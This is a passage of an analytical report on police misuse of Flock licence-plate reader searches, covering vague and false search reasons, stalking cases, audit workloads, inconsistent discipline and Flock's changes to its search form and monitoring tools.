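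Spokane's network audit mostly records searches by outside agencies, so Fall River, Massachusetts, is a more useful example of a single department's habits. Lennon (2026), in *Fall River police entered vague, nonsensical reasons for Flock searches*, reviewed five years of the city's data for the New Bedford Light, a local news outlet. Fall River police ran more than 15,000 searches in 2025, or over 40 a day. Their reasons included "investigation", "inv", "invest", a period and single letters. Officers mashed the keyboard in "a few instances", entering reasons such as "mnl;k", and gave no reason at all for a few searches. They entered no case number or call number for most searches.

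Lennon found that Fall River's officers rarely typed random letters but usually left out the case number. If other departments are similar, the jokes have drawn attention away from a larger problem. A search marked "inv" with a genuine case number is easier to check than one marked "burglary" without a number.

The volume of searches may explain some of the short entries. Spokane County's sheriff's office averaged more than 550 searches a day, and people who fill in the same form repeatedly will start to abbreviate. That is a reasonable excuse for writing "inv" but a poor one for leaving out the case number, which is usually only a few characters long.

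Individual habits can also distort the totals. One Wisconsin officer entered a single period as the reason for nearly 400 searches, so a count of searches without a reason would include hundreds from one person. The Mississippi officer's 11 "bad guy" searches are a smaller example. A police chief might fix hundreds of bad entries by talking to one officer, and somebody with access to the department's log could have spotted the problem by sorting one column.

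### From a bad reason to a bad search

Alajaji and Maass accuse police of searching "without providing any legitimate justification," which fairly describes the blank entries, the jokes and the random letters. But an officer can have a good reason and fail to enter it, and some of the departments that EFF contacted said this was true of their searches. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but an outsider with only the log cannot show that they were wrong.

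Alajaji and Maass go further when they describe police tracking people for "personal whims" and sometimes, "seemingly", for laughs. The last claim needs the word "seemingly", because EFF couldn't show that an officer tracked somebody for fun without knowing whose car it was and what the officer was working on, and neither "LMAO" nor "idk" provides that. The entries do support EFF's complaint about weak audits, because some of these habits went on for a long time. The first and last Barberton "LOL" searches were more than two years apart.

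The entries also don't show the rate of misuse. For a rough comparison, the "TBD" searches would be about one in 1,900 of the 12 million searches that EFF collected in 2025, although the September analysis may have used a larger or smaller set. Koebler counts only dozens of officers who typed jokes or gibberish, and even if they had run a thousand such searches between them, that would be one in 12,000. Improper searches could be more or less common than these figures suggest, since some of the joke searches were probably legitimate and some searches with sensible reasons were not.

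Reliably estimating how many searches were improper would require a random sample of all searches, including those marked "theft" or "stolen vehicle". Someone would have to check each one against the department's case files and question the officer if no case matched. This would also show whether searches with joke reasons are more likely to be improper than the rest. Outsiders can't do this from the logs alone, because police hold the case files.

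The result of the comparison is hard to predict. An officer who is careless with the form may also be careless about whom to look up, but an officer who knows that a search is improper has reason to type something dull, because a joke stands out to anybody who reads the log. The jokes are better evidence of what officers expected from their supervisors, since officers who thought somebody would read their reasons would probably not have typed "shithead".

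The entries also show that the form accepted almost anything, even for a search of 83,000 cameras. A basic check could have rejected blanks and single characters, but not "LMAO". It might also have led officers to type "investigation" instead, which would make the logs look better but no easier to verify.

A stated reason is useful mainly because a reviewer can check whether it is true. If an officer enters "robbery" and there was no robbery, the department has caught a lie. "LMAO" makes no claim to check, so the reviewer has to work from the plate, the time and the officer's memory. After a year or two and hundreds of other searches, an officer may honestly not remember what a routine search marked "idk" was for.

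## Plausible lies and candid reasons

Officers accused of tracking partners or acquaintances have often entered ordinary reasons such as "theft" or "investigation". Officers plainly stated their purpose in some of the searches that caused the most public anger.

### The 717 searches in Florida

In August 2026, Florida authorities arrested Christopher Goodson, a Haines City police officer, on suspicion of using Flock to follow his estranged wife's car. *Haines City officer arrested for misusing Flock cameras to track estranged wife* (Massarelli and Bayron, 2026) reports that investigators counted 717 unauthorized searches made between September 2024 and June 2026.

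According to WSB-TV's *Affidavit*, Goodson's stated reasons included road rage, reckless driving, drug possession, traffic infractions, theft, fleeing police and assault. Investigators found that the wife had never been part of a criminal investigation and that nobody had listed her car in connection with a crime. If they are right, at least the reasons that named crimes were false, though traffic infractions may not count as crimes.

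Each of these entries would have looked routine on its own, but together they were implausible because they connected one car with half a dozen unrelated kinds of offense. In September 2025 alone, Goodson allegedly searched for the car 280 times, an average of more than nine times a day. A supervisor could have easily spotted this by sorting the department's log by plate, but could have missed it by reading only the reasons.

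The searches came to light because The Washington Post contacted Goodson's wife about them. She texted him about it, and on August 10 he told a supervisor that he had made "several inquiries". He said he had wanted to know where his children were when they were with her.

Fish (2026) reports in *Haines City Police Officer Arrested After Allegedly Using FLOCK Cameras* that Goodson faces one count of official misconduct and one computer offense, both third-degree felonies. At the time of the August reports, he had not been convicted, was on paid leave, and planned to resign. According to the affidavit, he has admitted to some of the searches.

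### "Investigation" in Milwaukee

The Milwaukee case ended in a conviction. FOX6 News' *Milwaukee police officer charged with misconduct over Flock searches* describes a criminal complaint against Josue Ayala, who searched for one plate 124 times and another 55 times between March 26 and May 26, 2025, while on duty. The plates belonged to a woman he dated and another of her partners. Ayala gave "investigation" as the reason for every search.

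The Milwaukee Police Department (2026) says it learned of the allegation in December 2025, about six months after the last of these searches. Hawley (2026), a US senator, writes in *Hawley Op-Ed*, his account of why he is investigating Flock, that the system's audit had missed Ayala and that a private citizen who looked up his own plate on a public website caught him. TMJ4's *Former Milwaukee officer pleads guilty to misdemeanor for stalking ex-girlfriend* reports that one of the two victims was a Milwaukee police officer, so this "private citizen" may have been Ayala's colleague.

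Ayala agreed to resign, and prosecutors charged him with a misdemeanor, attempted misconduct in public office, instead of a felony. He pleaded guilty in June 2026. Prosecutors asked for only a fine, but on July 15 a judge sentenced him to a year's probation and a $500 fine (Spencer, 2026, *Former Milwaukee police officer sentenced for misusing Flock camera system*).

IBTimes UK's *Police Surveillance Abuse Exposed as Officers Face Allegations* cites the ACLU of Wisconsin, which counted more than 1,000 uses of "investigation" as a search reason by Milwaukee police in 2025 and argued that they made it impossible to tell lawful searches from abuse. That is true if one looks only at the reason column. But Ayala's 179 searches could make up as much as 18% of that count, and 124 searches for one plate in two months should have looked odd to anyone who checked the plates.

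### Welfare checks and borrowed case numbers

An officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, chose a reason that is harder to check. *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites a criminal complaint that says he admitted searching for his girlfriend's car and labeling the searches "welfare". Police use the term for checking that somebody is safe. An investigator alleges in an affidavit that the officer wanted to know whether she had gone to an abortion clinic.

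A welfare check doesn't require a crime, so a reviewer who found no matching criminal case would have little reason to be suspicious. The searches came to light after the woman filed a complaint. The officer at first pleaded not guilty, but WSB-TV reports that in August 2026 a Menasha officer pleaded no contest to misusing Flock and received six months in jail and three years' probation.

A real case number can still be misleading. FOX 35 Orlando's *Sumter County sheriff's detective fired, arrested over alleged database misuse* reports that a Florida detective allegedly entered case numbers from unrelated investigations and created false electronic records to make personal searches look official. An internal audit found irregular activity in July 2026. If the allegation is true, software that checked only whether a case existed would not have flagged these searches. A reviewer would have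 had to open each case file to see whether it mentioned the car.

### "Locate" in North Manchester

It isn't clear that anybody lied in North Manchester, Indiana, where Bob Sklar, a critic of local government, found 63 searches for his car. WDRB reports that the reasons included Sklar's last name, "PATROL" and "Locate", which one town officer used many times. "Locate" is probably true, because the lookup tool is for finding cars. But it could describe almost any lookup, and it doesn't explain why anyone wanted to find Sklar's car.

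Some of the searches went back 30 days, and the widest covered about 98,000 cameras. Sklar says that before he knew about the searches, an officer asked him how his trip to Philadelphia had been.

The county sheriff's office says its searches were meant "to ensure officer safety during traffic stops". That might explain checking whether the driver was wanted, but it is hard to see how a month of the driver's movements would make a stop safer. The statement covers only the sheriff's searches, and the town police had not explained theirs when WDRB published its report.

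As of August 2026, WDRB had reported no charges against Sklar or the officers. Indiana has no statewide law on plate readers, and WDRB concluded that the searches appeared to be legal. When asked about police tracking their critics, Flock said that each agency sets its own policies and should answer for its own searches.

Police in Akron, Ohio, tracked a prominent activist who had criticized them and gave the reason as "activist recording". The Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) lists this as a violation of department policy. The target in North Manchester was also a critic, but Akron's entry was specific enough to check against a rule.

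### The Texas abortion search

On May 9, 2025, a sergeant at the sheriff's office in Johnson County, Texas, ran two searches with the reason "had an abortion, search for female". The first covered a week of sightings from 17,684 cameras, and the second a month from 83,345.

After 404 Media reported the second search, the sheriff said it had been for the woman's safety. Flock repeated this explanation, writing that deputies had been looking for a missing person who was never under criminal investigation, and accused EFF of misleading the public. Langley, Flock's chief executive, told Forbes that the case showed everything "working as it should be".

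Records that EFF later obtained contradict much of this account. Deputies had opened a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus". In a sworn affidavit, the lead detective described collecting evidence of the abortion from the woman's partner and consulting the district attorney's office about charging her. The office replied that state law did not allow it. The partner had called the sheriff's office about two weeks after the abortion, so she was probably no longer in danger of bleeding to death. The affidavit mentions no worried relatives.

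One document does support the sheriff. The sergeant who ran the searches wrote that officers at the house had told him about a large amount of blood, and that he feared the partner had hurt the woman and her children. But he wrote this on June 5, after the sheriff had given his explanation to the press. He had not been at the house, and the detective who had been there did not describe finding any blood.

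The sergeant may still have been worried, and with good reason. The woman later told deputies that her partner had choked her and held a gun to her head, and prosecutors charged him over the assault. Deputies could have been concerned for her safety while investigating her. But the records disprove the claim that she was never under investigation.

Both searches listed the case number of the death investigation, which allowed EFF to connect them to the police report. The candid reason alerted the public to the search, and the case number made it possible to check what officials said about it.

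In response, the Illinois secretary of state asked the state's attorney general to investigate, and senior Democrats on the House Oversight Committee began an inquiry into Flock. If the sergeant had typed "welfare" as the reason, his search would probably have gone unnoticed among the millions of others.

### Immigration, protests and school places

Candid reasons also exposed immigration searches, such as those Berkeley found by looking for "ICE" and "CBP". Whether such a search is allowed can depend on where the camera is. According to the Institute for Justice's database, out-of-state authorities searched San Francisco's data more than 1.6 million times, including for immigration enforcement, which California law forbids. Agencies from outside Minnesota searched the data of Twin Cities suburbs in civil immigration cases, although state law limits the use of such data to criminal cases.

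An officer may not know another state's rules, so the camera's owner needs to know the purpose of the search. A city that finds "ICE" in its log has grounds to object, but it has none if the officer wrote only "investigation". Flock says it has paused the access it gave Border Patrol during a trial in early 2025, but some local police have lent federal agents their logins.

EFF (2025) collected 12 million searches and found that hundreds, by more than 50 agencies, were connected with protests. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38 of them. Officers in Beaumont, Texas, entered "KINGS DAY PROTEST" as the reason for six searches on the day of the No Kings marches in June 2025, and many entries elsewhere were just "protest".

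That word does not show whether police were investigating a crime at a protest or monitoring the people who attended. EFF accepts that some of the searches may have concerned real crimes. A few, such as an Arizona search marked "no kings rock threat", seem to have been meant to protect protesters. Police in Tempe, Arizona, searched for any red vehicle within a certain period, which suggests they had a description of one car and were not compiling a list of everyone there. For most entries, an outsider would need the police reports to know the purpose of the search.

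A properly filled-in reason can also leave out what makes a search controversial. A Border Patrol officer ran seven searches for a motorist under "assault on agent" and "18 usc 111", the federal law against assaulting officers. The motorist had raised his middle finger at Border Patrol vehicles carrying detainees, then allegedly pulled in front of one and slowed down, forcing it to brake hard. He faced federal charges in August 2025, so the entry matched a real case, but it didn't mention that the dispute had involved a protest.

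The police department of Buford City Schools, a Georgia district with about 6,000 students, ran more than 375 searches between January 2025 and March 2026 to check whether families lived in the district, according to EFF. These made up more than half of the department's plate searches, and some covered over 5,800 networks across the country. Officers wrote out the purpose or abbreviated it to "RV", for residency verification, which an outsider could easily mistake for a type of vehicle.

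A spokesperson for the district defended the searches, saying that its schools are highly sought after, that it has continuing problems with residency fraud, and that Flock is one of the tools it uses to protect places for local families. Such fraud does take places from other children, but a plate search also reveals where a family goes at night and on weekends. Checking whether a car is usually near a Buford address would not require searching thousands of networks outside the city.

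Police in Delhi Township, Ohio, ran 35 searches related to students. They told EFF that they were investigating suspected false statements, which can be a felony, and not routinely checking new families. They also promised to change how they document such searches, "to increase accountability and help avoid any confusion". More detail would increase accountability, but the police could also avoid trouble by using a less revealing label.

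Some entries may look worse than the searches behind them. The police chief in Davidson, North Carolina, told EFF that the entry "Employment Background" was a "poor choice of words". He said a background check had turned up a possible violation of a protective order, and the search concerned that violation. If so, a more careful description would have protected the department from an unfair accusation.

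### "As vague as permissible"

An officer who types "investigation" as the reason for a search is less likely to end up in a news story than one who types "protest", because so many others type the same thing. EFF estimated that about 20% of the 12 million searches it reviewed in 2025 had vague reasons, which would be some 2.4 million. It suggested that these could hide abortion cases, the monitoring of protests or the stalking of a spouse. They could also hide a great deal of ordinary police work, which a keyword search can't distinguish from those uses.

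In December 2025, a police bulletin advised users to keep the reason for a search "as vague as permissible" and gave "Investigation" as an example. *FBI Circulates Bulletin* (van Pelt, 2026) attributes it to the Houston Investigative Support Center and an associated research team. 404 Media's *Police Told to Be ‘as Vague as Permissible’* describes the source as a Houston-area intelligence center whose members include the FBI and ICE. An FBI agent in Atlanta forwarded the bulletin to colleagues on December 11.

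The bulletin's stated purpose was officer safety. In the summary, the agent warned that suspects could use van Pelt's website to learn that police were investigating them, and might then retaliate against officers or people cooperating with them. 404 Media objects that the bulletin offered no evidence of people using the site this way. But the first part of the warning was reasonable, because suspects could use the site to learn they were being investigated.

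Vague reasons do little to solve that problem. A suspect who finds dozens of recent searches for his own car already knows police are looking for it, whether the reason is "robbery" or "investigation". Flock's redactions, announced days earlier, would also make it much harder to connect a reason to a person. The bulletin's advice to redact sensitive information before releasing logs and to search a smaller area would protect investigations without making the reasons useless to supervisors.

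Van Pelt, whose website was the bulletin's target, goes too far in calling the bulletin's advice "federal policy". A regional center made the recommendation and an FBI agent passed it on, and the word "permissible" left departments free to require more. The bulletin also doesn't show how many officers followed the advice, and many needed no encouragement. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that a local group opposed to Flock in Joplin, Missouri, found that 85% of police searches there had a one-word reason and less than 3% were linked to a criminal case.

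Police in Oceanside, California, had responded to public scrutiny in the opposite way. The department's *Flock Search Procedure Update* (2025) told officers to fill in both the reason and the case number before every search, for transparency and consistency. These entries give critics more to find, but also give the department a way to defend a legitimate search.

A case number is less useful for checking a search if the case file omits that search. 404 Media's *‘DO NOT MENTION ALPR USAGE’* quotes a November 2025 policy from Wapello County, Iowa, that tells deputies to leave plate readers out of their reports unless mentioning them is absolutely necessary. Deputies may write "county resources" instead, but must tell the truth if an attorney asks directly. The sheriff says that deputies verify the cameras' information and that keeping methods private stops criminals from evading them. But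 someone comparing the county's search log with its reports could find no mention of a proper search in the reports.

### What each kind of reason can reveal

A true reason and a well-chosen false one look the same in a log. The table assumes that the reader can see the plate.

| Reason | What the log can reveal | What outside evidence could settle |
|---|---|---|
| True: "had an abortion, search for female" | The stated purpose, and whether it seems to conflict with a law or policy | The case file and sworn statements can confirm the purpose and fill in what the entry left out |
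| Vague: "investigation", "Locate" | Little about the purpose, but repeated searches for one car may stand out | A case file that mentions the car, or the officer's explanation and some way to check it |
| Joking: "LMAO" | That the officer did not take the form seriously; the purpose remains unknown | The same as for a vague reason, plus the owner's identity and any connection to the officer |
| False: "theft", for an estranged wife's car | An apparently proper purpose, unless the same car appears under many unrelated offenses | Whether the alleged crime happened, whether the car was connected with it, and whether the officer knew the owner |

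## Who reviews the logs and what happens to officers

An officer's own agency decides whether a search was proper and what to do if it wasn't. Flock said the same in a September 2026 letter to Senator Hawley, according to TechSpot, and added that it does not keep "a single consolidated count of confirmed customer misuse".

A practical reason to leave the judgment to the officer's employer is that it has the case files and Flock doesn't. But only Flock has every agency's logs. Nobody has both, so nobody can say how often police across the country misuse the system. Flock could at least ask its customers to report the misuse they confirm.

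When Langley announced new requirements for customers in August, he said he had come to think that Flock had "a responsibility, maybe an obligation even", to set the standard for the communities it serves, according to KQ2. The requirements still leave each agency to judge its own officers. Chuck Wexler, who runs the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing think tank, told Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, that a balance between privacy and crime prevention is more likely to come from department policy than from company changes.

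If an outside officer runs a bad search on an agency's cameras, the agency can complain to the officer's employer or stop sharing. One police department that van Pelt quotes reviewed its sharing in December 2025 and removed all out-of-state access. Removing that much access over a single bad search shuts out thousands of officers who did nothing wrong, and the offender can still search other agencies' cameras.

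Some agencies don't know who has access to their data. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident's records request showed that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorized access to the city's data, according to the Institute for Justice. The authorities shut down and covered the cameras.

Leaving discipline to the agency works badly when the accused officer runs it. The Marshall Project (2026) notes that officers accused of tracking people in Kansas and Georgia were police chiefs. In Creve Coeur, Illinois, the chief and deputy chief resigned in August 2026 over allegations that they had tracked the chief's ex-wife. The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* reports that the chief had allegedly told other officers to track her too. An officer there who noticed the searches would have had to report them outside the department.

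### Reading other agencies' searches

Many cities require police to audit the logs. Van Pelt estimates that a "sleepy Virginia town" that promises to review nationwide searches of its cameras would have to review about 150,000 a week. He doesn't explain how he got that number.

If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each search, the work would take 1,250 hours a week, or about 31 people working full time. Many small towns have fewer police officers than that. The assumption favors the town, because 30 seconds is enough time to read the row but not to open a case file.

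Released logs suggest that the estimate is somewhat high but plausible. The log that 404 Media obtained, with more than 700,000 searches from June 2025, averages about 163,000 a week. Spokane County's network audit, which RANGE Media reviewed, averaged about 93,000. San Jose's database received 3,965,519 searches between June 5, 2024, and June 17, 2025, or about 73,000 a week, according to Briefly's *EFF's Investigations Expose Flock Safety's Surveillance Abuses*, a repost of EFF's review of the year. San Jose's figure may be lower partly because California bans sharing across state lines.

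| Searches to review | Number a week | Hours at 30 seconds each | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Virginia town, van Pelt's estimate | 150,000 | 1,250 | 31 |
| 404 Media's log, June 2025 | 163,000 | 1,360 | 34 |
| Spokane County's network audit | 93,000 | 770 | 19 |
| San Jose's database | 73,000 | 610 | 15 |
| Spokane County sheriff's own searches | 3,900 | 33 | Fewer than 1 |
| Fall River police's own searches | 290 | 2.4 | Fewer than 1 |

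Even at San Jose's rate, few departments could review every search. If 1,000 towns each reviewed 150,000 searches a week, they would need about 31,000 reviewers in total. Those reviewers would mostly be reading the same rows, because a nationwide search appears in thousands of network audits.

Van Pelt calculates that if even a fraction of Flock's customers kept their promises, police departments would exchange about two million calls or emails a day about reasons such as "inv" and "sus", but he has not heard of one. His total seems to assume that hundreds of agencies would each question the same search. At 150,000 searches a week, with EFF's estimate that a fifth have vague reasons, nearly 470 agencies would have to question every vague entry. No sensible audit would require that, and van Pelt wouldn't necessarily hear about a private call between two departments. He is still right to doubt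 the promises, because no small town could keep them if they meant reading every search.

A town could search its log for particular words instead, as Berkeley did with "ICE" and "CBP". This takes minutes, but it finds only officers who entered their real reason. Towns can no longer sort network audits by officer or plate to find repeated searches for one car, because Flock removed both columns in December 2025. Kilmer notes that if the Milwaukee officer who searched for one plate 124 times did so now, this change would keep those searches hidden.

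### Reading one's own

An officer's employer has far less to review because it checks only its own officers' searches. At 30 seconds per search, one person would need about 33 hours a week to review those of the Spokane County sheriff's office, a heavy user, and less than two and a half hours for Fall River's. The employer also has the unredacted organization audit, so a reviewer can sort by plate and start with any car that an officer has looked up unusually often.

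It therefore makes sense for each employer to check its own officers, as long as it actually does so. In a lawsuit against Norfolk, Virginia, the Institute for Justice found that three reasons, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches over two years. One officer repeatedly entered "la la la la", and nobody noticed. At about 2,200 searches a week, spending 30 seconds checking each one would have taken about 18 hours, roughly half of one employee's work week.

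The Washington Post found that many departments had not done basic oversight, according to *Washington Post Investigation Finds Police Misuse of Flock License Plate Camera Network* (2026). These included the departments of two officers who were disciplined because of the newspaper's reporting. In Lufkin, Texas, an officer allegedly searched more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew, which a basic check should have caught.

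### What departments told EFF

EFF asked departments about the jokes and random letters it had found, and Koebler reports that many had done nothing about them. Departments said they had counseled the officers who typed "hehe" and "idk", and several others said they would investigate. One department took no action over "idiot" because the officer's union contract allowed internal investigations only within 90 days, and the department had learned of the entry too late.

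Counseling usually means a talk with a supervisor. That is proportionate if the search was legitimate and the officer merely treated the form as a joke, but the department would have to check whether that was the case.

If the 90-day limit runs from the date of the search, as it seems to have done in that case, a yearly audit would come too late for about three quarters of the searches it covered. A monthly audit would leave about two months to investigate even the oldest searches. Outsiders who depend on public records are usually too slow to meet the limit. EFF published in September 2026, when the limit would already have expired for every search from 2023 to 2025.

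Time limits on discipline have a fair purpose, because memories of routine searches fade. But the department had the entry in its log from the first day. Starting the limit when a supervisor learned of the problem would avoid penalizing the department for finding it late, although it would also reward a department that never checked its logs.

Police in Waukesha, Wisconsin, also acted after the Wisconsin Examiner asked about hundreds of searches with only a period entered as the reason. A spokesperson said the department had counseled and retrained the one officer responsible. The Examiner found that departments in the state responded inconsistently to vague reasons.

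### Audits that found misuse

Audits can quickly turn up suspicious searches. In August 2026, police in St. Charles County, Missouri, found what they called an "abnormal pattern of searches" two days after Flock told the chief about its audit tool, which flags unusual activity. *A Missouri police department axes Flock cameras after staffer's 'egregious misuse'* (Davis, 2026) reports that a civilian employee had allegedly used the system for personal reasons. The employee resigned during the investigation, and the department stopped using the cameras.

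The searches were evidently easy to find once somebody looked, so the earlier delay is hard to excuse. The employee was a civilian, which shows that a review limited to sworn officers would miss some of the people with accounts. Ending the program prevents further misuse in the department, but it also gives up whatever the cameras contributed to its cases. The county police could have kept the cameras and audited the accounts, but residents might not have trusted those audits after the chief had missed a pattern that took two days to find.

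A captain in Colleton County, South Carolina, had been auditing the agency's searches by hand, Police1 reports. On August 11 the sheriff gave the job to the office that handles professional misconduct, and the next day the agency turned on Flock's tool. A day later the tool flagged about 2,700 unauthorized searches by one employee, whom the sheriff fired on August 20. To miss that many, the manual audits must have either covered very few searches or not compared plates.

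Neither case needed subtle analysis, so the tool may have helped mainly by running a simple check that nobody had been doing. About a third of Flock's agency customers had turned it on by August, according to KQ2, so similar searches may have gone unnoticed in the logs of many others.

Other audits in 2026 also led to departures. The Savannah, Georgia, police department fired six employees, four of them officers, for searches that it said it learned of through Flock's voluntary audit function. They had allegedly looked up friends and relatives and let an officer from another agency use the city's cameras. In Hall County, Georgia, an audit of the whole sheriff's office brought the number of departures there to seven, according to the Gainesville Times' *Hall County Flock camera audit concludes with seventh employee gone*. One deputy had run ten searches for a co-worker who had no access. CBS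 News' *Georgia sheriff criticizes Flock after audit ends with deputies fired* reports that the sheriff blamed both his profession and the company, which he said had "failed from the beginning" to include safeguards.

Some agencies audit their users routinely. Temple, Texas, now does so twice a month under a new police chief and has found one officer who misused the system, according to KXXV. In Chandler, Arizona, a routine audit in August 2026 found an anomaly that police work could not explain, the first in three years, according to the City of Chandler's *Chandler Discontinues Use of Flock’s Automated License Plate Readers* (2026). The officer admitted misusing the system and resigned, FOX 10 Phoenix's *Chandler police officer admits to misusing Flock camera system and resigns* reports, and the city gave up its 40 cameras. Chandler's officers may have behaved well during those three years,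 or the earlier audits may have missed something.

Even when an audit finds misuse, the department may not have started it on its own initiative. The sheriff of Franklin County, Ohio, said that reports of misuse elsewhere, including at the Columbus police, had prompted the review that flagged one of his deputies (WYSU's *Franklin County Sheriff's Office investigating potential misuse of Flock cameras by deputy* (2026)). When the sheriff's office in Barrow County, Georgia, announced an investigator's arrest and resignation, it described its audit as self-initiated (WSB-TV's *Investigator resigns after allegations of misusing Flock Safety system, sheriff’s office says* (2026)), but the announcement came in late October, after months of national news about such cases.

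Romano (2026) reports in *Former Fort Pierce officer accused of using Flock cameras, police databases* that an audit in Fort Pierce, Florida, found 382 unauthorized searches by a former officer who now faces four felony counts. The Institute for Justice says the case came to light after a media outlet contacted the department. The outlet's inquiry may have prompted the audit, which then established how many searches there were. If so, the case shows that a log can help investigate an officer already under suspicion, but not that departments discover misuse by reviewing their logs.

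Two agencies responded by requiring approval before a search. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Inside the Gwinnett County police audit that exposed license plate data abuse* reports that officers in Gwinnett County, Georgia, must now send a request and justification to a supervisor, who decides whether the search is needed and runs it. The department also retrained all its officers and halved its retention period to 15 days. Deputies in Colleton County no longer have standing access. The sheriff or chief deputy must grant them access for a specific case and audit its use once the case closes.

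These checks make it harder to run a search with a reason like "idk", because another person has to approve the purpose. They also take more of supervisors' time and could delay urgent searches. They do little if the supervisor misuses the system or approves requests without asking questions.

### Different penalties for similar searches

There is no standard penalty for misuse, and punishments differed in three cases listed by the Institute for Justice. An officer in Deer Park, Texas, who searched for one plate 165 times for reasons unrelated to work received a ten-day suspension and a transfer to patrol. Police in Mauldin, South Carolina, fired an officer over 166 searches for a former partner. In Joliet, Illinois, a lieutenant accused of using 153 searches to track a female officer lost his job and faces criminal charges.

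The number of searches doesn't show how serious the misuse was, because following an ex-partner is much worse than repeatedly looking up one's own car. But agencies punish even the minor cases differently. In Tift County, Georgia, a deputy who had looked himself up was demoted and lost his access to sensitive data. The police chief in Moody, Alabama, fired an officer but said there was "no victim in this case". The sheriff's office in Racine County, Wisconsin, suspended an investigator for ten days (Hanson, 2026, *Racine County Sheriff's Office Flock misuse, investigator suspended*).

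State laws, union contracts and officers' earlier records probably explain some of the differences. Criminal charges also depend on prosecutors, who may conclude that a firing offense is not a crime. San Jose fired an officer for allegedly tracking a domestic violence victim on behalf of her abuser, but he did not face charges. Idaho's attorney general found no crime in a sheriff's hundreds of searches for his wife's vehicle, though the sheriff retired two years before his term ended.

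Flock leaves discipline to its customers, so the penalty for the same conduct depends largely on the officer's employer. Joke entries are among the milder forms of misconduct, and the strongest response known from EFF's inquiries is counseling. An officer who types "LMAO" as the reason for a legitimate search hardly deserves to be fired, but a department that ignores such entries is likely to see more of them.

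### How much misuse goes undetected

The published counts of known misuse measure different things. According to Longreads (2026), The Washington Post found at least 50 officers charged with or accused of misusing Flock "and other systems", so some of the cases may not involve Flock's cameras. *Officers accused of turning Flock network into a women-stalking tool* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) describes all 50 as accused of tracking women they knew. Rankin and Lauer describe many, but not all, of the Post's cases as searches for partners or relatives, so Krištopaitytė's description is too narrow.

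WDRB reports that InvestigateTV counted more than 70 cases in which law enforcement employees were put on leave, fired, arrested or convicted over their use of Flock. The Institute for Justice database has listed 197 incidents, but these include mistaken stops, unauthorized sharing and other brands of camera. The two counts overlap heavily, so they can't be added together.

Flock points to arrests as evidence that auditing works. In July 2026, after five police officers in Albany, Georgia, were fired and then arrested, Flock (2026) said in a press release that its audit records had played a key role. The company also says that agencies identified more misuse after it introduced its audit tool. The tool does seem to have caught people who had previously gone undetected, as in Colleton County. But the ACLU (2026) objects that without knowing how many offenders there are, one can't tell whether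 the checks catch 95% of them or 5%.

The 50 arrests in the Post's count don't show how many offenders there are, because the total also depends on what share of offenders the checks catch. If all 50 people arrested are guilty and the checks catch 95% of offenders, there are about 53 in total, three of them undiscovered. If the checks catch 5%, there are 1,000 offenders, or about one for every four of the 3,900 agencies whose searches EFF collected in 2025, and 950 of them are undiscovered.

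The Institute for Justice reviewed dozens of cases involving officers' romantic interests and found that internal investigations had first uncovered only a few. Most came to light after victims went to the police, often with a broader complaint of stalking, which means the departments' own checks had not caught them in time. Reporters found some others by spotting odd patterns in released logs.

If audits had first uncovered ten of the 50, for example, they would have caught 20% of offenders if there were no others, and a smaller share if there were. Audits as departments ran them before the summer of 2026 are therefore very unlikely to have caught close to 95%. The main objection is that a department can settle an internal finding quietly, while a victim's complaint is more likely to end in court and in the news, so the Institute's method would undercount successful audits. It would also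 undercount offenders, because its list omits those who resign quietly.

The tool could catch a much higher share of misuse than the old audits did, but its published successes are mostly easy cases, since someone who runs 2,700 improper searches stands out. The Marshall Project reports that an officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, accused of tracking an ex-girlfriend, had allegedly run just five unauthorized searches, few enough to easily go unnoticed among ordinary police work. Because the known cases skew toward officers who searched heavily, they may give a misleading picture of those who ran only one or two improper searches.

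Agencies could test the tool inexpensively by running it on old logs that contain proven misuse and seeing how much it flags. They could include cases with only a few searches so that heavy users don't inflate the result. This would measure how well the tool finds known kinds of misuse, but not how much misuse there is.

To estimate what share of officers who misuse the system get caught by their departments, independent reviewers would need to take a random sample of user accounts from many agencies, including accounts that had never raised suspicion. They would compare each officer's searches with the case files, ask about any that didn't match, and only then check which officers the department had already caught. If they found 20 officers misusing the system and the departments had caught five of them, the estimated detection rate would be 25%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly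 be anywhere from about 10% to 50%, but even that range would exclude both of the ACLU's extremes.

Reviewers could instead check a random sample to estimate what share of searches are improper. If they checked 3,000 and found no improper ones, they could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000. At ten minutes each, long enough to open the case file, the checks would take 500 hours. That is less than half the time the hypothetical Virginia town would need every week to glance at each outside search.

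Minnesota already has a form of outside review. West Saint Paul's police hired the Minnesota Security Consortium, an information security organization for local governments, to audit their Flock system against the state's law on plate readers. The consortium's *West Saint Paul Police Department 2026 ALPR Audit (Flock System)* (2026) says that the consortium does not operate the department's plate readers or have access to them. That keeps the auditor separate from the people it checks, but presumably also makes it rely on records the department supplies. For a sample to be independent, the auditor would have to choose which searches to examine and get the complete log rows, with the officers' names and the plates.

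## Flock's changes to the search form and its monitoring tools

Flock has changed its search form several times since June 2025, usually by adding settings that were optional for agencies. On August 13, 2026, about a week after The Washington Post reported on officers who tracked partners, Flock announced that it would make two optional settings compulsory: a case number requirement and Audit Assistance, which flags unusual searches. *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards* (Langley, 2026) set the deadline at the end of the year, so some agencies could still be searching without either in early December.

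Some press accounts make the changes sound further along than they were. Duffy wrote in *Flock rolls out new police auditing and accountability controls following surveillance concerns* that Flock "is now requiring" the monitoring tool, though the same sentence gives the year-end deadline. Rankin and Lauer give January 1, effectively the same date.

Accounts differ on the status of automatic lockouts for suspicious users. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026) reported that Flock was still considering them, while Langley wrote the same day that the company would introduce them. TechSpot reported in late September that Flock was still working on the feature. A version of Langley's post dated November 11 still refers to lockouts in the future tense.

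| Change | When it began | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Search-term filter | June 2025, for Illinois cameras | In force; automatic in states with clear laws, optional elsewhere |
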